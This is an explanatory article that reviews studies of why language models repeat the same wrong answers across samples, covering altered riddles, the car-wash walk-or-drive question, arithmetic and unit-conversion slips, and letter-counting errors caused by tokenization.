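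The models' explanations give mixed evidence on whether they took the altered wording for a mistake. In one *PHANTOM RECALL* variant, three ants on a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. They all go the same way, so the probability is zero. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and gave the original puzzle's answer of 3/4. The wording is so odd that many readers would do the same, and the model stated its assumption. In the lion puzzle, none of the models suggested that "three days" should have been "three years". They claimed that three days without food kills a lion. A model's explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer, but this one doesn't fit with the models having spotted a misprint.

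Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the altered riddles correctly, and the other models answered a third to more than half of them correctly, even though the answers they had memorized were wrong for these versions. The claim that models don't reason at all is therefore also too strong. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that familiar wording makes the familiar answer more probable, often by enough to outweigh a detail that the model can use correctly in other settings.

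Whether most samples recall the old solution or assume the same misprint, a majority vote returns an answer to a question the user didn't ask. This can be serious when the unusual detail is the important one. For example, a doctor who assumed that an unusual finding was a misprint could miss the correct diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) tests models on medical cases in which subtle evidence contradicts the familiar diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis 60.9% of the time, more often than some less capable models, and a model's size had no meaningful relationship to how often it made this error.

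### Models released since mid-2026

All the models in these studies came out before mid-2026, and later ones may well do better. The available evidence on newer models comes from tests that only partly overlap with altered puzzles. One of these, SimpleBench, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. In June 2026, its website listed Claude Fable as the best model, with 81.9%, just below the 83.7% average of nine people. According to Tabbit, which summarizes the leaderboard, the later Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. Both scores are above the human average, but nine people are too few for a precise comparison.

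A model with a high average score can still fail repeatedly on some questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar questions. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they passed only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families when passing required consistent success across repeated attempts and similar questions. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about what an image shows, so altered riddles can account for only a small part of the errors.

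## Why did most models say to walk to the car wash?

A model can also miss an obvious answer when there is no famous riddle to recall. In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

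The question states the distance but doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash. For most trips, a distance of 50 meters would be reason enough to walk. Here the distance is irrelevant, but it led many models to answer "walk" in every sample.

### How 53 models voted

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. In a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times. Opper also sells tools meant to make models more reliable, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published each model's score, so we can work out which answer a vote would have picked.

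| Right answers out of 10 | Models | Effect of a ten-run vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | None (always right) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4.1 Reasoning | Helps |
| 7 | GPT-5 | Helps |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 | Helps |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | None (tie) |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro | Hurts |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | Hurts |
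| 1 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | Hurts |
| 0 | The other 33 | None (always wrong) |

The models gave 106 right answers in 530 runs, an average accuracy of 20.0%. A vote among each model's runs would have been right for nine models and tied for one. With a coin toss to break the tie, voting lowers average accuracy to 17.9%. It helps four models, hurts ten and makes no difference to the other 39, mostly because their answers never varied.

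Ten runs are too few to classify every model with confidence. A model that is right exactly half the time would score six or better in 38% of such tests, so GLM-4.7 may not benefit from voting. A model that says "drive" a quarter of the time would still score zero in about 6% of tests, so a few of the 33 models that scored zero may sometimes be right. But hardly any of them could be right more than half the time, as they would have to be for voting to help.

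Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons for walking, that the distance is short and that walking saves time and fuel. Some right answers also had little to do with needing the car at the car wash. In the raw results that Opper released, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite chose "drive" ten times, usually for convenience, and never stated plainly that walking would leave the car behind. Sonar Pro's argument for driving was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters.

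### Is the question ambiguous?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for leaving out necessary information. The car could already be at the car wash, or the user could walk over first to see whether there is a line. Five of Claude Opus 4.1's ten explanations were like the second case. They recommended walking over first to look around or pay, but acknowledged that the car would have to be driven there at some point.

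Opper also had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". So most people understood the question as intended, though a substantial minority either read it differently or answered carelessly. The results don't include people's reasons, so we can't tell which. A majority vote among people would still usually be right. At that rate, most of a randomly chosen group of 11 would choose "drive" about 94% of the time.

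Ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors. It might lead a model to answer "walk" sometimes, but 33 models did so every time, and they mostly cited time and fuel, not a first visit. Models also seem to have learned that the car is needed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Because that question gives away the answer, the correction shows only that the model can use the fact once someone points to it.

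*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between knowing a fact and using it. The researchers tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that can't work, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, with numbers added to invite a calculation. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went ahead on 44.0% of the requests, and avoided the trap on only 27.1%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided it on 54.8%. These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose and rewrote the requests to make models fail.

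### Distance still matters when it shouldn't

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly distance affects the answer. They used seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can read directly. After the question, their program added the word "Final:" and computed

*s* = log *p*(WALK) − log *p*(DRIVE)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At +2.2, "walk" is nine times as probable, so about one answer in ten would be "drive" and a majority vote over many answers would almost never be right. With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the models had average scores between +2.2 and +13.8, and a score of +13.8 means odds of about a million to one in favor of "walk". The models wrote no chain of thought before answering, so these odds may not apply when a model reasons first.

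Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If a model treated the car as a strict requirement, its score for the car wash would stay on the driving side at every distance. If the car were just one more consideration, the score would fall with distance as it does for coffee, but from a lower starting point:

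*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ

where *d* is the distance and δ is the shift caused by needing the car. All seven models fit the second description better.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift (δ) | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
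| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Every model is more likely to recommend driving when the task requires the car, but for six of them the short distance has a larger effect, so they still recommend walking. Qwen3-32B, for instance, recommends walking to a car wash one kilometer away.

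The paper calls the shift roughly constant, which is true of some models but not all. For Qwen3-8B, the two scores differ by 8.8 at 10 meters, compared with an average of 4.9. The paper also cites the high correlation between the two curves (0.80 to 0.97), but this shows only that both fall with distance in a similar way, and the gap between them could still change. The main conclusion doesn't depend on a constant shift, because a model that treated the car as a requirement wouldn't change its answer with distance.

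### Why GPT-OSS-120B gets it right

GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" for all six wordings of the car wash question. Its shift of −2.5 is almost the same as that of Qwen3.5-27B, which got all six wrong, but GPT-OSS-120B hardly favors walking in the first place. Its score is only +0.9 even for coffee 10 meters away, so a modest shift is enough to reach the right answer. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that it takes the car into account.

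With the same shift, Qwen3-32B's score at 10 meters would be 8.4 − 2.5 = +5.9, and it would still recommend walking. Qwen3-4B has by far the largest shift, four times that of GPT-OSS-120B, yet it favors walking to the car wash more strongly than any other model. So we can't tell from a right answer to this one question which model gives the most weight to the car.

GPT-OSS-120B's advantage disappears when the shift is smaller. In a similar question about replacing a flat tire, the need for the car shifted its score by only −0.5 on average, and it slightly favored walking when the tire shop was 10 meters away. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on a broader set of everyday questions with an unstated condition. On questions that require an object to be present, as the car wash question does, GPT-OSS-120B was right 31.7% of the time, the second-lowest score. In Opper's test, which worded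 the car wash question slightly differently and asked for reasons, it answered correctly in only one of ten runs.

### Questions with and without the hidden condition

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test without understanding it. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. People checked that each edit reversed the better choice. To answer both questions in a pair correctly, a model has to recognize whether the hidden condition applies.

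If *p*ₐ is how often a model chooses the option required by the condition when it applies, and *p*ᵣ is how often it chooses that option after the edit has removed the condition, its selectivity is

*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always answers "drive" scores 0, even though it gets every car wash question right. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, drawing seven samples per question. The table shows scores for five of them and for the people who checked the questions. The last column covers only questions where an object has to be present.

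| | Follows the condition when it applies | Follows it when it doesn't | Selectivity | Right when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real condition but applied an absent one on 19 of the 100 questions. We calculate from the paper's counts that about 97% of its samples on those 19 questions were wrong. Each question has only two options, so the wrong samples all agree, and a majority vote among the samples would give the wrong answer on all 19.

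Walking when the car is needed is the more serious error, because someone who walks to a car wash to have a car washed has wasted the trip, while someone who drives there to buy a gift card still gets the card. The models also remained most prone to this error. When an object had to be present, they were right 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types of condition. On a question about going across the street to have new tires put on a car, an average of only 46% of the models' answers were to drive.

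The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed. The original car wash scenario seems to have been dropped. Its label in the earlier set, A1-001, is on the list of questions that failed the human checks even after a rewrite. The paper doesn't say which check it failed, so we can't conclude that people found the original question unclear.

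### Can a better prompt fix it?

Jo tried to correct the answer by changing the prompt. Given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in none of 20 runs. When told to work through the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and as getting the person there in the other three. When told where the car was parked but not given these steps, it answered correctly only 6 times.

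*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, found that the improvement was fragile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the same short prompt. But when Jo placed the four steps inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a job-interview app, the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt encouraged the model to lead with specifics. In a separate trial, the model first answered "Walk", then worked through the steps and concluded that the user had to drive.

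Both studies used a single question and one model at a time, and neither checked whether the prompt would also make the model recommend driving when walking was fine. Li and colleagues tested this with three other prompts on four models. Of the 12 combinations, only asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy when a condition applied, and made it apply absent conditions more often. The prompt therefore didn't fix the model's poor results on questions where an object has to be present.

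Li and colleagues didn't try Jo's prompt, so these tests don't rule it out. But they show that a higher score on car wash questions doesn't establish that a prompt has improved the model's reasoning. The same applies to the large gains from prompting that Wu and colleagues report. Every request in their test contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would also score well.

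### Do newer models still say "walk"?

Many models still gave the wrong answer months after the question spread online. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks (writing as chorrocks) tried a version of it on consumer chat apps in May 2026 and counted 21 clear failures in 51 runs. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with reasoning mode off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3.6-Plus, which failed in all three of its modes. Horrocks ran most settings only once, and the prompt said that the car was dirty but not that the user wanted to wash it.

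By June 2026, 36 of the 49 models in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, including GPT-5.5, had chosen walking. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro chose driving, and all three gave the reason that the car had to be at the car wash. Another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, recorded 22 answers for walking and 12 for driving.

These polls took one answer from each model, so they can't show which answer each model gives most often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right ten times out of ten in February, but chose walking in the 49-model poll. Claude Opus 4.6 also made no mistakes on the CORE-100 questions where an object has to be present. A model's usual answer can evidently depend on how the program presents the question and on whether the model reasons first.

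These results don't cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra Pro, which later scored above the human average on SimpleBench. Even if they answer this question correctly, they may have learned the answer from the many online discussions of it. IBM quotes its researcher Marina Danilevsky as saying that models had already learned the example, but the June polls show that most had not. Less familiar pairs of errands, such as having tires fitted and buying a gift card at the same shop, would test the newest models better.

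## Which arithmetic and unit mistakes recur in every sample?

A model can get a calculation wrong by slipping in one step, such as forgetting to carry a 1, or by choosing the wrong method. Slips tend to produce different wrong answers in different samples, so taking the most common answer usually removes them. A wrong method leads to the same wrong answer every time the model carries it out correctly.

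Each of these three school problems has a tempting wrong method:

| Problem | Tempting method | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver goes out at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is the average speed? | Average the two speeds | 50 km/h | 48 km/h |
| How many square centimeters are there in 3 square meters? | Multiply by 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| A price of $100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. What is it now? | Cancel the two changes | $100 | $96 |

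In the first problem, the driver spends more time at the lower speed. If the road is 120 km long, the trip takes 2 hours out and 3 hours back, which is 240 km in 5 hours. The average speed over equal distances at speeds *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). In the second, a square meter measures 100 centimeters by 100 centimeters, so it contains 10,000 square centimeters. In the third, the rise is 20% of $100 but the fall is 20% of $120. A rise and a fall by the same fraction *x* leave 1 − *x*² of the original price.

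Suppose a model uses the tempting method with probability *m* and otherwise the right one. Whichever it uses, it makes a slip with probability *s*, and the slips scatter. Then

share of samples with the tempting answer = *m*(1 − *s*)

share with the right answer = (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)

With *m* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, 48% of the samples give 50 km/h, 32% give 48 km/h and the other 20% are scattered. Better arithmetic wouldn't change the most common answer, because slips reduce both answers' shares in the same proportion. With many samples, the most common answer is right only if *m* is below one half.

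### Do models make these three mistakes?

There is little published evidence on which arithmetic and unit mistakes recur in every sample. *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023) reports results on a version of the average-speed problem with 60 km/h out and 120 km/h back, where the right answer is 80 km/h and the tempting one is 90. ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard had three tries each, and all were right except one of ChatGPT-3.5's. A majority vote over each chatbot's three answers would therefore have been right for all three.

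Dream-Instruct-7B, a small model, failed a related problem in *Latent Refinement Decoding* (2025). A woman has walked 6 of 12 miles in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole distance. She has 1 hour left for the other 6 miles, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour. The model answered 4 because it used the target average as her speed for the rest of the walk. That is a mistake of method, but the paper prints only one such answer, and the model correctly answered 6 when the researchers generated its text differently.

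No published test seems to directly cover the square-meter conversion or the 20% rise and fall. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) has the closest case for percentages. A bag of marbles costs $20, and the price rises by 20% of the original price every two months. After 36 months there have been 18 rises of $4, so the bag costs $92. Five models gave five different wrong answers: 219, 532, 767, 800 and 9,057.

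Two of these numbers seem to come from the same wrong method. Raising the price by 20% of its latest value, rather than its original value, gives $532 after 18 rises and $767 after 20. One model apparently applied the correct 18 rises, while the other applied two too many. Models that make the same mistake of method can therefore still give different answers if their later steps are unreliable. Improving a model's arithmetic could even make its wrong answers agree more.

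### Do slips scatter?

When a language model gets a sum wrong, often only one digit is wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right total is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit. GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 20 numbers.

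Levy and Geva attribute this to how the models store numbers. They trained probes to read a number from the internal state of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes that read each decimal digit separately recovered the whole number about 91% of the time, but probes that read its value directly did so less than 1% of the time. If a model handles the hundreds, tens and units separately, a fault in one needn't affect the others. The researchers also changed a digit in Llama's internal state. The output changed to match exactly in only 10% to 15% of cases, so the digits probably aren't the model's only record of a number.

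A mistake in a single digit can produce many different wrong totals. There are 26 other three-digit numbers that differ from 833 in exactly one digit. If a model gave the right total in half of its samples, and 80% of its errors were spread evenly over those 26 numbers, each would appear in only about 1.5% of the samples. A real model won't spread its errors evenly, but one wrong total would have to account for a very large share of them to become the most common answer.

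Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a theory of how slips build up in long calculations. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The researchers assume that the model gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these small errors add up as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The probability that the whole answer is right is then

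*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

where *c* is the length of the task, *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. For *q* = 2 this simplifies to

*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy stays high at first and then drops quickly, from 98% for a task of length 50 to 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

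Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, such as multiplication and reversing a list. In most cases, it fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt required a fixed digit-by-digit procedure. The researchers suspect that without that requirement, the model uses different procedures for numbers of different lengths.

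The theory gives reasons both for and against expecting voting to help. Few wrong tokens compete at any one point, but a long calculation has many points where a slip can occur, so different slips should give different answers. However, the randomness in the formula comes from averaging over different questions, and the error on any one question is fixed. The researchers also say that temperature plays no role in their analysis. Taken literally, this means a model would make the same slip in every sample. They also sketch a more detailed version in which each token has a probability. There, the right and wrong tokens would be nearly tied close to the threshold, so samples would differ, but far beyond it the same slip would recur.

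Drawing many samples of the same sum would show whether slips vary from sample to sample, but neither paper did this. The best evidence that they do is still the success of voting across samples, such as PaLM-540B's large gain on grade-school problems.

### Unit errors

A model can calculate correctly and still give a neat wrong answer by stating the result without converting its units. Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this with generated word problems. One problem was to find the total length, in meters, of 11 boards that were each 330 centimeters long. Mistral Small 4 multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimeters, then answered 3,630 meters instead of 36.3.

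On 1,000 such problems, Mistral was right 98.0% of the time when the quantities were already in the unit of the answer, but 69.9% of the time when they needed converting. Of its 301 errors on the problems that needed conversion, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Its accuracy on these problems was 44% for repeated lengths, like the boards, and 61% for fractions of a container's capacity, but at least 93% for the other two types. The other four systems (three versions of Qwen3.5, and GPT-OSS-20B) scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the problems that needed conversion.

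Mistral and the Qwen models all had reasoning mode off. Mistral's typical response was 11 tokens long, so it wrote almost no working, while the Qwen models typically wrote 168 to 205 tokens. Longer working may have helped the Qwen models convert the units, although they differ from Mistral in many other ways.

These results come from one response per problem at temperature 0, so they don't show how often the same error would recur. Atta-Duncan also drew three random samples for each of 120 problems, but only in the original wording, which needed no conversion. In another part of the test, the program asked each problem in three forms and accepted an answer if two of them agreed. The forms included fractions and, for most types of problem, converted units. The program accepted no wrong answers, so the other forms must have outvoted any unit errors. On the full set of problems, a model gave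 the same wrong value in every form at most 0.3% of the time. Changing how a question states its quantities can therefore stop a model from repeating an error that it might repeat if sampled several times on the same wording.

Models can also make systematic errors when they only have to compare two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how far apart two quantities are by

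log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

where *r* is the number and *s* is the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m this is about −0.04, which means that 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when the difference was large and poorly when it was close to zero.

The researchers then tried to predict which quantity Qwen3-4B-Base would prefer, using pairs of lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The true difference explained only 2% of the variation in its preference, while which number is larger and which unit is larger together explained 76%. In the example these two cues conflict, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a centimeter is smaller than a meter. A model that relies on such cues will make the same kind of error on many questions, and because each question has only two possible answers, its wrong samples will also agree.

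A wrong unit conversion can spread through a chain of thought unnoticed. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers inserted unit errors into partly written solutions. GPT-4o-mini carried one of these errors through to a final answer of 9,600 seconds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were mostly unaffected. But many of the questions didn't specify the unit of the answer, which makes the results harder to interpret. The experiment also didn't measure how often models make unit errors themselves.

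Converting money also requires knowing an exchange rate. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) tested seven open models on financial facts and found an average accuracy of 62.5% in US dollars, 53.1% in euros and 1.3% in Uzbek sums. These averages don't show whether the wrong answers matched each other.

### Numbers that don't matter

An irrelevant number in a problem can lead a model to add the same unnecessary step repeatedly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

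Adding clauses of this kind lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause made little difference to some, but it helped others considerably, including some that were weaker on the ordinary problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

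Later work weakens that conclusion. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy again fell sharply. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the new clauses to be irrelevant, and on those problems accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could be chance. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's shots later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

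This filter might have removed some fair questions, because a language model classified which clauses could mislead others. A second model using the same labels kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but accuracy still didn't fall measurably. The newer models therefore seem to ignore numbers that are clearly irrelevant. The kiwi problem is less ambiguous than the basketball one, because small kiwis still count toward the total, so ambiguity doesn't explain all the older models' errors.

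Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the original open models and found a statistically significant change for only eight. The new problems also had larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change for half of those eight. Some of the reported reasoning failures were therefore probably ordinary mistakes on harder arithmetic.

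### Recurring patterns and faulty questions

Vendrow and colleagues checked 15 older tests by hand and looked for patterns in the errors that remained. One pattern involved division. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each needs buses with 6 seats, so it needs 4,422 / 6 = 737 buses. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737, remarked that there can't be a fraction of a bus, and rounded up to 738. The division was exact, though many bus problems do require rounding up.

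Vendrow and colleagues wrote more division problems and found that the model made this error more often when the right answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when it was prime. A vote would remove the error if the model rounded up occasionally on every problem, but not if it always rounded up on some problems and never on others. The paper reports only the average rate, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

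When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event on more than 85% of 100 test questions, sometimes right after stating which event came first. If a model's average error rate is 85%, it must be wrong more than half the time on at least 70% of the questions, so a majority vote over many samples would get those questions wrong.

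Models also shared a mistake of method on a problem about a party. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 people, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. Ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered $18, which you get by allowing for the absent guests twice.

But many apparent errors on school mathematics came from faults in the tests. The next table shows the faults that Vendrow and colleagues found in four of these tests. The last column shows the share of the models' apparent errors that disappeared after the researchers removed or corrected the faulty questions.

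| Test | Questions checked | Badly written questions | Wrong answer keys | Errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high school math | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

Few of the faults were wrong answer keys. In one of these, the answer to a SVAMP question is 14 bags of cookies, a number given in the question itself, but the key lists 2. Badly written questions were much more common, such as one in GSM8K that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. The true number of faults may be higher, because the researchers inspected only questions where at least one model's answer differed from the key.

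Such faults can make systematic errors look more common than they are. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer in every sample appears to make the same mistake every time. A faulty marking program can have the same effect. In Atta-Duncan's test, GPT-OSS-20B at first scored 1.7% on problems with numbers in scientific notation, because the program couldn't read answers such as 1.494 × 10⁴. Once it could, the score was 98.8%.

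## Why do models miscount letters and misjudge decimals?

Many language models have answered that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three, and that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, when it is smaller. Both questions are simple, but they depend on single letters or digits, which a model's tokens can hide. They also have only a few plausible answers, so wrong samples often give the same answer.

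### How tokens hide letters

Developers usually choose a model's tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters (strictly, from bytes, the units in which computers store text). As Ni (2026) explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, it then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbors into a new token. Suppose a tiny training text contains "berry" five times, "merry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. These are the first four merges:

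| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | "berry" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 10 | b, er, r, y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | b, er, ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 8 | b, erry |
| 4 | b + erry | 5 | berry |

"Berry" is now a single token, while "merry" is still two tokens, "m" and "erry". A real tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, uses tens of thousands of merges learned from a very large text.

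*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The older GPT-4 tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). In order, GPT-4o's tokens contain zero, one and two r's, while GPT-4's contain one, zero and two. The split can also change with a capital letter, a space before the word or adjacent punctuation.

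A model receives each token as its number in the vocabulary, not as letters. It uses the number for "berry" to look up an embedding, a long list of values adjusted during training. Nothing in the number indicates that "berry" has two r's. A model can learn this from its training text, such as pages that spell words out, but it has to learn the spellings of many tokens separately. Rabe and colleagues found 11 entries for "apple" alone in GPT-4's vocabulary.

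Every sample starts from the same tokens, so drawing more samples can't restore the letters lost in tokenization. The model can use what it has learned about a token's spelling, but if it has learned the spelling badly, its samples will probably share the same errors.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, requesting only a number. There is one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 every time, so a vote among the ten answers would have been wrong. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

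The grouping of letters into tokens doesn't fully explain this mistake. DEEPSEEK splits into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so its only D is a token by itself. To count correctly, the model must also have learned that the other three tokens contain no D, but it seems odd that a gap in what it learned about "EEP" and "SEE" would lead to an answer of 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

### Hidden letters or poor counting?

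Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about tokens. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) changed the tokens but kept the count the same by writing each random string of a's and b's in four ways: as plain text (abbab), with spaces (a b b a b), with commas (a, b, b, a, b), and with each letter in quotation marks between commas. Tokenizers usually merge several letters of a plain string into one token. Spaces and commas separate the letters, although a letter can still merge with the space or comma beside it. In the version with quotation marks, every letter is its own token.

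GPT-4o mini then counted the letters in each string, either answering directly or writing a running count. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly for 1,000 strings in each length range.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
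| Commas | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

When the model wrote a running count, giving each letter its own token raised accuracy from 45.7% to 96.8% on the shorter strings and from 2.0% to 56.1% on the longer ones. On the plain strings of 30 to 40 letters, every wrong count of a's was too low, as we would expect if the model missed letters inside tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote a running count, did better but showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy on the longer strings was 50.6% for plain text and 91.4% with commas, its best format.

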